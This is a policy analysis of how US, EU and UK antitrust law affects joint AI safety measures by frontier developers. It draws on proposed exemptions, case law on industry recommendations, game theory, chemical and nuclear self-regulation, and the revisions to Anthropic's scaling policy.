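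The exemption might give a company's lawyers only limited reassurance, because it is an affirmative defence. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, with other motives playing no more than an insubstantial part. A plaintiff would argue that the real purpose of a joint slowdown was to save on computing. The bill would lower a company's chance of losing a lawsuit over a genuine safety measure, but the company could still have to pay for a long dispute about its motives.

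A conditional antitrust exemption can still leave rivals open to lawsuits. After the MIT case, Congress allowed universities to agree on common principles for financial aid if they admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. In 2022, former students sued a group of leading universities, claiming that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. By the end of 2024, twelve universities had agreed to pay about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing.

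Supporters of the bill have also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, offered an earlier version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. If Congress does not pass the measure before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

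### Promises to the government

Companies can also make safety promises to the government instead of to one another. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises carry little antitrust risk, because a company that hires an auditor can still release a model and doesn't need its rivals' consent to release it.

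An accord that limited releases would be much riskier, because the president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by inviting companies to sign an accord. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Court answered that officials could not grant immunity this way, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies had not used it. The car makers had also started with the government's encouragement, and a later administration could view an AI accord differently from the one that arranged it.

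Congress has since created a formal procedure that might suit AI better. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The procedure offers much stronger protection than an accord, but only for agreements that officials are willing to sponsor and supervise.

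### The dispute over an exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that some precautions work only if every leading developer takes them. Just Security gives the example of a new model with dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to trusted partners, partly because foreign developers could train their own models on the outputs of a widely available one. If a rival released a comparable model to everybody, those developers could copy that one instead, and Anthropic's restraint would achieve little. Similarly, a developer may be willing to give the government 90 days to examine a model before release, but only if its competitors do the same.

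Felstead wants more legal certainty but not freedom from antitrust scrutiny. Besides new guidelines, he suggests amending the 1993 Act to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. His proposal is stricter than the Banks–Schiff bill, which provides for confidential notices and sets no time limit. Google has endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, but Google's statement mentions threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks, not joint delays.

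Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that new technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. The same expert said the engineers' case might bar weighing safety against competition. That is a good reason for agencies not to promise to weigh the two, but if the case does rule out a safety defence for a joint delay, Congress would have to create one, since agency guidance cannot.

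Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The argument is convincing for testing and incident reports, which already carry little risk. It is harder to see which procedure, other than a government-sponsored agreement, would protect a cap on the pace of development.

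Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and would instead set terms for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Singh is concerned about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors could not. Singh does not dispute that advanced models are dangerous, but wants the government to check that security is the real reason for leaving others out. A business review could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and what the members may use it for.

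Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, objects to companies asking for an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination, in remarks he described as his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). New rules could keep small competitors out of the market, and an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

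Ferguson's argument is much stronger against that broad exemption than against the information-sharing part of the Banks–Schiff bill. Small developers could use the bill too, and warning a rival about an attack does not make it harder for anyone to enter the market. Ferguson also voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so the FTC may be willing to issue new ones.

Many people who want AI companies to be more careful would rather have the government set the rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, spent September pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. In a letter to the Senate that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government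 and not by AI companies. Two of the signatories, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, had endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill in July, so they evidently saw no contradiction between letting companies cooperate on security and making them obey public rules.

The two sides disagree more about who should decide when a joint delay is necessary than about whether AI is dangerous. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, the companies would decide, and the government or a court could overrule them later. Congress could answer much of the criticism by requiring the Justice Department to approve each delay, publish its reasons and set an end date. Approval would take time, which is a serious drawback if a model is about to be released. But a developer can hold back its own dangerous model while it waits for a decision, and needs the exemption only to ask its rivals to do the same.

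## Recommendations under European and UK competition law

The Banks–Schiff bill would not protect AI developers in Europe even if Congress passed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell their models there, and the European Union applies its competition law to foreign companies that carry out an arrangement in its market. Calling a safety practice a recommendation also helps less than it does in the United States, because EU law covers the decisions of trade associations as well as agreements between firms. In Europe, a safety body therefore has to rely mainly on showing that its recommendations do not harm competition.

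### Agreements, concerted practices and association decisions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (Article 85 in older cases) prohibits coordination between companies that may affect trade between member states and has the object or effect of restricting competition. Coordination restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful by nature, as price fixing is, and the authorities do not have to examine its effects. The article covers agreements, concerted practices and decisions by associations of undertakings. An "undertaking" is any entity engaged in business. The European Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, defines an agreement in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) as a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate, which is close to the conscious commitment that American courts look for.

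A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and then act on it in the market. In a 1972 case about dye prices, *SA Française des Matières Colorantes v Commission*, the European Court of Justice condemned cooperation that removes rivals' uncertainty about one another's conduct, such as the size and date of a price rise. A single meeting can be enough, as the Court held in 2009 in a case about five Dutch mobile phone operators that had met once to discuss dealers' commissions. The Court presumes that a company that hears a competitor's plans and stays in the market takes them into account. If one developer tells a working group when it will release an unannounced model, the other members would be wise to object openly or report the disclosure, because silence could make them liable.

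Conscious parallelism is lawful in Europe too. In the European Court of Justice's *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), wood pulp producers had announced similar prices every quarter, often at almost the same time. The Court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. It found a better explanation in the market, where buyers and sellers passed on news of prices very quickly. Five developers that separately copied a published safety threshold could use the same defence, but it would not cover the industry body's decision to publish the threshold.

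European competition law can apply to an association's decision without a separate agreement among its members. The European Commission describes an association as a body through which similar businesses coordinate their conduct on the market. The Frontier Model Forum, with six competitors on its board, would probably qualify. An American plaintiff who can't show that the members agreed to follow one of the Forum's briefs may have no case, whereas a European authority can examine whether the brief itself restricts competition.

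The penalties also differ. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can sue for their losses in national courts but cannot recover treble damages. In Europe, a developer therefore has more to fear from the regulator, relative to customers' lawsuits, than it does in the United States.

### Four recommendations before the Court of Justice

In *Cementhandelaren v Commission* (1972), the European Court of Justice ruled against a cement dealers' association that set "target prices" for orders of 100 tonnes or more. The association accounted for about two-thirds of the cement sold in the Netherlands. It said that members rarely kept to the targets, and some had sold packed cement at up to 12% below them. The Court reasoned that even a target lets each dealer predict with reasonable certainty what the others will charge. But these dealers also had to make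 a demonstrable profit on every sale, and the association carried out inspections and imposed penalties. The judgment is therefore weak authority against a recommendation without binding rules or enforcement.

In *Van Landewyck v Commission* (1980), the association of Belgian tobacco manufacturers had recommended how its members should classify wholesalers and retailers, what margins to allow them and how soon to demand payment. The Court treated the recommendation as a faithful expression of how the manufacturers intended to behave. De Smedt (1988), in *EEC Competition Rules Apply to the Insurance Sector*, quotes the Court's broader principle that Article 85(1) of the EEC Treaty applies to associations whose activities are "calculated to produce the results which it aims to suppress".

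The third case is the closest to a safety recommendation. Belgium required washing machines and dishwashers to meet standards that protected drinking water from contamination. Manufacturers and official importers arranged to put a conformity label on approved machines, but independent importers, who brought in the same brands from other countries, could not get the label. The water suppliers' association recommended that its members take account of the scheme, and suppliers in Brussels, Antwerp and Ghent began checking for labels in people's homes. In *Nv Iaz International Belgium And Others v Commission Of The European Communities* (1983), usually called IAZ, the European Court of Justice held that a non-binding recommendation can still infringe the article if compliance with it appreciably influences competition. The scheme's aim of protecting public health did not exempt it.

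The last case, *Verband der Sachversicherer v Commission* (1987), concerned German property insurers. After fire insurance premiums had fallen for years, a committee of their association recommended raising them by 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the circumstances. The association argued that this was only a recommendation and that the committee could not bind anybody. According to De Smedt, the Court looked instead at the recommendation's mandatory wording, the board's approval and the association's power under its own rules to coordinate its members. It also noted that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had responded by adding a matching clause to their contracts. The Court concluded that the recommendation, whatever its legal status, reflected the association's resolve to coordinate its members' conduct.

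An intention to coordinate the members therefore matters more than the document's label. Compliance sometimes matters too. In IAZ, the recommendation influenced competition because of the water suppliers' inspections. But when the German insurers argued that their members would not have put the increases into practice, the Court replied that it did not need to examine the effects of a recommendation whose object was to fix prices.

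It is less clear whether an association must also be able to punish its members. De Smedt thinks it must, noting that the insurers' association could expel a member for serious breaches of its rules, and considers the Court's failure to mention this an oversight. But the Court may have thought it unnecessary, since it had already ruled against a non-binding recommendation in IAZ. A safety body would be unwise to assume that it falls outside Article 101 because it has no penalties.

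A brief recommending a test for biological risks would thus probably count as an association's decision, because it would be published to influence what developers do. It would still be lawful if the test did not restrict competition. A recommendation to hold back every new model for two months would carry much greater legal risk, because its aim would be to limit output. The insurers' case suggests that the authorities might not need to show that anybody had followed it.

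### When a standard raises no concern

The Commission nevertheless gives industry bodies a good reason to keep their standards voluntary. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard will generally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- Nobody is under an obligation to comply with it.
- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing it.
- The procedure is transparent, so outsiders can learn about planned, current and finished work in good time.
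- Anyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Suppose six leading developers write a testing brief in private, publish it free of charge and make it voluntary. They meet the conditions on compliance and access but not the one on participation, because a start-up cannot see the drafts or vote on the text. They also fail the condition on transparency if outsiders first hear of the work when it is finished. A stronger disclaimer would not fix these failures, because voluntary wording satisfies only one of the four conditions, the one on compliance.

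If the brief misses a condition, its developers have to assess its likely effects, but it is not presumed unlawful. A standard that covers only minor features of a product raises less concern than one that covers most of it. Limiting participation may be harmless if rival standards compete, if the group could not otherwise have agreed on a text, or if the group is closed only at the start and lets all competitors in at the major milestones. Consulting outsiders reduces the risk further.

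In 1986 the European Commission dealt with a similar group, X/Open, in which computer makers chose common standards for software based on the Unix operating system. X/Open published its results, but the Commission found that its closed membership restricted competition, because outsiders could not influence the standards and members gained technical knowledge and a head start in using them. The Commission exempted the group anyway, partly because admitting every applicant would have made the work unmanageable and partly because X/Open was willing to publish its results quickly. The Frontier Model Forum could make both arguments, but its position would be weaker if it recommended a threshold that suited its members' products and not an outsider's. The Commission considers a safety standard likely to be unlawful if it is written, for no good reason, so that a newcomer's equally good product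 cannot meet it.

Wide adoption is not a problem in itself. In another of the Commission's examples, electricity suppliers use their association's optional terms in about 80% of customer contracts, but the terms do not cover prices and are unlikely to harm competition. This is consistent with IAZ, where the problem was that the recommendation kept cheaper machines out of people's homes. A safety body can hope that every developer runs its test without losing its defence, as long as the test does not exclude anyone.

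A binding standard is harder to defend. The legal risk rises significantly if members may make only compliant products, and the European Commission says that making a standard obligatory for an industry is "in principle not indispensable". The Commission is also wary of giving one organisation the exclusive right to test for compliance, so developers in Europe, as in the United States, should accept more than one evaluator.

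### The exemption and sustainability standards

Coordination that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Unlike American defendants in a per se case, companies can make this argument even for a restriction by object, although they seldom succeed.

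European law is also slightly more open to benefits that reach customers as members of the public. In the earlier example of a two-month delay, customers lost $100 million of use and avoided only $30 million of a $2 billion disaster, so the delay would fail in Europe as well. But if a quarter of the population used the model and would have borne a quarter of the damage, the European Commission's method could count $500 million as a benefit to them, which would outweigh the $100 million loss. The developers would still have to substantiate that figure, which is difficult for a disaster that has never happened, and show that no less restrictive measure would have worked.

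Existing regulation can weaken a claim that cooperation is indispensable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. If the law already requires companies to do something, the Commission does not accept that they need a restrictive agreement to do it. They may still need one to go substantially further than the law requires, or to comply faster or more cheaply.

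The European Commission accepts binding rules more readily when a standard serves sustainability. Members can bind themselves to such a standard, provided they remain free to exceed it and outsiders remain free to ignore it. Among the other conditions, the process must be open and transparent, latecomers must be able to adopt the standard, and members may exchange only the sensitive information they need. In addition, either the standard must not lead to a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participating companies must together hold no more than 20% of any affected market. The Commission also counts a system for monitoring compliance in the standard's favour.

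These rules would suit a shared duty to test models, but it is uncertain whether AI safety counts as a sustainability aim. The Commission's open-ended list of such aims includes human rights and resilient infrastructure but does not mention AI safety. Developers could ask the Commission for informal guidance, which it offers on new questions about sustainability agreements. That guidance is unlikely to cover a joint delay, because an agreement that limits its members' output of the product concerned does not count as a sustainability standard.

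### The car makers that agreed not to clean better

On 8 July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition on cleaner diesel cars. American car makers had settled a similar accusation in 1969, but Volkswagen and BMW admitted the infringement. They and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. For more than five years, they colluded not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology was available, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

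According to the European Commission, the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. A bigger tank lets a car use more of the fluid, and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly, without more frequent refills. Once each company knew roughly how large its competitors' tanks would be, it had less reason to fear that one of them would offer a cleaner car.

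According to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel, and the Commission cut the other companies' fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. AI developers could not count on the same reduction now.

The Commission also gave the companies guidance on the lawful parts of their cooperation, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and joint development of a software platform for controlling the dose. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the guidance would be made public, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers*. A common filler neck helps drivers refill any car and still lets each manufacturer make its exhaust as clean as it likes.

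AI developers can likewise agree on how to measure a safeguard's failures, but they should not agree on how well it will perform. If they told one another that their next models would resist 95% of attacks and that nobody needed to aim higher, they would repeat the car makers' mistake, even if the law required less.

### UK law

The United Kingdom kept essentially the same rules when it left the EU. Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements, concerted practices and decisions by associations, and the Act has its own version of the four-part exemption. British courts and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must generally avoid inconsistency with EU judgments from before 2021, although they can depart from them for specified reasons. All four cases on recommendations are therefore still relevant. The CMA's guidance on cooperation between competitors also counts open participation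 and the absence of a duty to comply in a standard's favour.

The CMA is more generous than the Commission towards agreements to fight climate change because it counts the benefits to all UK consumers, not just to those who buy the product. The same approach would make a joint AI safety measure much easier to justify, but the CMA applies it only to climate change agreements.

Under UK law, someone who arranges for competitors to fix prices or limit supply can go to prison for up to five years, whereas the European Commission can fine only companies and their associations. An executive who negotiated a joint delay to an AI model would therefore need legal advice separate from the company's. The offence does not apply if the companies arrange to publish the details in the prescribed way before they begin, but the companies could still be fined under the Competition Act.

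## What non-binding adoption does to safety assurance

Competition law in the United States and Europe gives an industry body good reasons to keep its safety practices voluntary, but a voluntary practice protects nobody unless developers follow it. The last premise of the argument for recommending practices is that letting each firm decide whether to adopt them reduces safety only slightly. Whether this is true depends on what a developer gains by skipping a safeguard and how sure it can be of what its rivals will do.

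### Two developers and one safeguard

Suppose two developers each decide, without consulting the other, whether to adopt a safeguard. The table gives one developer's payoff, which combines its profit, its reputation and the value it places on safety.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 4 | 0 |
| Developer skips | 3 | 2 |

A developer that adopts alone gets nothing, because its customers leave for the rival. If *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the rival will adopt, adopting is worth 4*p* on average, and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is at least as good as skipping when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

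Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers do best if both adopt, but they can easily end up with neither adopting. A developer that sees a 0.5 chance of its rival adopting expects 2 from adopting and 2.5 from skipping. A recommendation can solve this problem without binding anybody. If the developer learns that its rival's engineers helped write the recommendation and raises its estimate to 0.7, it expects 2.8 from adopting and 2.7 from skipping. One developer can also adopt the safeguard first, publicly and in a way that is hard to reverse. Its rival then gets 4 from adopting and 3 from skipping, so it adopts too.

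With six developers, the number in the Frontier Model Forum, it is harder for each to be confident that the others will adopt. If a single holdout does as much damage as the lone rival in the example, each developer needs a two-in-three chance that all five others will adopt. If the five decide independently, the developer has to be about 92% sure that each one will.

Now suppose that a developer that skips the safeguard while its rival adopts it gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it can sell a model while the rival holds one back. Skipping is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from adopting for any *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by skipping even if it is certain its rival will adopt, so reassurance won't help. Skipping is worth 2 − *p* more than adopting, so the penalty for it must be at least 1 if the developer is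 sure its rival will adopt, and at least 2 if it is sure the rival won't. These figures assume that every breach is detected. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty must be four times as large.

Some AI safeguards pose an easier problem than either game. Developers have their own reasons to run a basic test for biological risks, so a recommendation helps mainly by explaining how to run it well. Restricting access to a model with dangerous hacking skills, or giving the government 90 days to examine a model, resembles the assurance game. A long delay or a cap on the pace of development is more like the prisoner's dilemma.

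Sharing accident reports could be either. Felstead points out that developers learn faster from one another's failures and avoid repeating them, but a developer can learn just as much by reading its rivals' reports and writing none of its own. A group removes the temptation to do this if it shares reports only with companies that contribute them.

Outsiders can't see a company's payoffs, and a company that wants to skip a safeguard can always claim that competition forces it to. Evidence from other industries is therefore a better guide than a payoff table.

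### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, emergency planning and workers' safety. Every member had to adopt the codes, so Responsible Care was stricter on paper than an AI safety brief. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

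King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), attribute this leniency partly to antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The government already required these facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and line of business.

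Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In some of King and Lenox's estimates, members also improved more slowly than other firms. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. None of their estimates showed that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and an observer without data on non-members might have credited the programme with the reduction.

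Membership can even reduce safety assurance. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can work as a "smoke screen", because outsiders who cannot see what each company does will assume all members are equally careful. The least careful member gains the most. An AI developer could improve its reputation by sitting on the board of a safety body whose briefs it ignored.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that the whole industry often suffers from one firm's failure, which weakens that firm's reason to prevent it. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Reputation can also be a weak motive for prevention, because an association whose main problem is a bad reputation can try to improve its image without reducing pollution.

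Later research on Responsible Care is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but a companion paper found that the programme had cut accidents by more than two-thirds. These results make sense together because an accident can wreck a firm's own plant and injure its own workers, which gives the firm a strong private reason to follow good advice on preventing one, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI recommendations should likewise work better against failures that embarrass a developer in front of its customers than against dangers to people who never use its products.

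The chemical industry tightened the programme after the criticism. In a reply quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Members later needed outside certification for the management system too. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his work with Lenox played a direct role in the reforms.

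Certification stops members from assessing their own compliance, but its effect on pollution is less certain. The estimates of pollution and accidents mostly cover the years before certification. A certifier of a management system also checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, not how much it pollutes. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its testing procedures even if its model failed the tests.

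Nuclear power companies gave much more influence to their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors, who include staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. Chief executives hear one another's ratings in private, and a poor rating raises what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

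Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But INPO is only one case, and the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. INPO also had advantages that an AI safety body lacks. Power companies seldom competed for customers, so a company lost little business by admitting a fault to the others. The companies knew that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all, and that the regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice.

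The link to insurance would be easier to copy. An insurer that charges careless AI developers more penalizes them for skipping safeguards, without any agreement among the developers. An independent insurer would suit them better than a mutual one, because competitors that jointly owned an insurer and set its terms would be in the same position as a trade association that imposes sanctions. King and Lenox similarly recommended that "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the competition but know enough to judge each firm, enforce an industry's rules.

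### Promises in Washington and Seoul

AI companies have a shorter record, and most of the evidence concerns what they disclose. Fifteen of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

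Companies did worst on the promise to protect their model weights. Across three questions, the sixteen companies earned only about eight of a possible 48 points, and eleven scored zero. Some of those eleven largely did not develop models, so the promise was a poor fit for them, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public.

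The scores are therefore a poor measure of how safe the companies were, but a better measure of safety assurance, because rivals and customers can have little confidence in a safeguard that nobody has described. The White House set up no system to check on the companies or to tell the public what they had done. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that suit each company's business, and suggest that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they have done.

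The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. All six were also among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, so they had more time than later signatories. They are also large or well-funded developers with staff to write about safety. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the Forum made its members more careful or more open.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Outsiders can easily check whether a signatory has published a safety framework, but they will find it much harder to judge the framework's quality, and harder still to tell whether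 the company follows it.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, although that was a central part of what they had promised in Seoul. A low grade does not prove that a company acts carelessly, but it does mean that a rival reading the framework would learn little about when the company would pause. Companies also revise these documents, and Anthropic has since rewritten the best known of them.

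### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

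An unconditional promise makes sense in an assurance game, because rivals who believe it do best by adopting the safeguard too. Anthropic hoped for this kind of "race to the top", and Anthropic (2026), its explanation of the change, reports that it partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy also led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, among the safeguards it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. However, the company was judging its own record, and its rivals were also influenced by the UK government, which had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

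Anthropic was less satisfied with the thresholds meant to trigger stronger safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question either, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not clearly show that its models had crossed one.

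The safeguards for later levels were also going to cost much more, and some might have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that nobody could yet meet its highest security standard for model weights, a standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Penalising a developer does not help if it cannot provide the safeguard however much it spends.

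The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who likewise questioned making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

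The policy does contain three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close to such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
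- If any competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The promise to match careful competitors is a sensible strategy for an assurance game, though Anthropic wants strong evidence about all of them, which is far more than a two-in-three chance. If every developer wrote the same clause and waited for the others to supply the evidence, none would have to act first. The clause will therefore do more good if developers also publish a lot about themselves. Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which gives rivals and the public more information than the old policy did.

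Critics now question the value of any of these promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many promises, including the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far this amounted to breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who had developed the idea of such policies with the nonprofit evaluator METR in 2023, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks that ambitious goals do this better than specific commitments.

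Both can be right, because they judge different things. An ambitious goal may well get more work out of Anthropic's staff than a rigid rule they expect the company to rewrite. But a rival deciding whether to hold back its model needs to know what Anthropic will do when safety puts it at a competitive disadvantage. By Anthropic's account, competitors had not yet raced ahead while it paused, so it withdrew the promise before facing that test. After that, a sensible rival would put less weight on any promise a company can withdraw on its own, including a new one from Anthropic.

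### The case for flexibility

The same history also gives a good reason to let companies revise their rules. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. In October 2024 it dropped some of its fixed testing requirements because research had shown that specific methods could quickly become outdated. If six competitors had bound themselves to those methods, they would have needed a new agreement to drop them, and perhaps new legal advice on whether they could.

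Flexibility also lets a company lower a standard just as it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from ordinary users getting around its filters. That may be correct, but outsiders have trouble telling whether such a change improves the policy or weakens it. The board can approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, and they can take effect on the day the public learns of them.

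An industry body that requires little of its members can attract more of them. Only about one in ten of the chemical firms that King and Lenox studied took part in Responsible Care, though they were mostly large and owned a third of the facilities. AI companies differ more from one another than chemical companies do. A rule about protecting model weights makes sense for OpenAI but not for a company that builds products on other developers' models. But a wide membership is less valuable if the newcomers join for the reputation.

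Binding rules may also require only what the most reluctant member will accept. Suppose six developers would spend at most 2, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 20 days on a safety test. A rule that needs everyone's consent can require only two days. A recommendation can set the figure at 15, and if each developer spends as many days as it is willing to, up to that figure, the average is 8.5 days. In its own policy, Anthropic likewise recommends more ambitious measures to the industry than it promises to take itself.

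Developers could still test for longer under the two-day rule, but the more reluctant ones could cite it to justify stopping at two days. Its advantage is that even the least careful developer would have to do some testing. This matters a great deal for some dangers, because a terrorist looking for help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest protections, regardless of how much testing developers do on average. For such dangers, a safety body could set a binding minimum with little antitrust risk and recommend much more testing.

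### Binding a firm without a promise to its rivals

A developer can also make its commitments harder to break without promising anything to a competitor. The simplest way is to state publicly what it does. The FTC Act also bans deceptive practices, so if a company tells customers it tests every model, that claim must be true. In 2020, the FTC accused Zoom, the video-call company, of claiming for years to offer end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to set up a security programme and undergo an outside assessment every two years.

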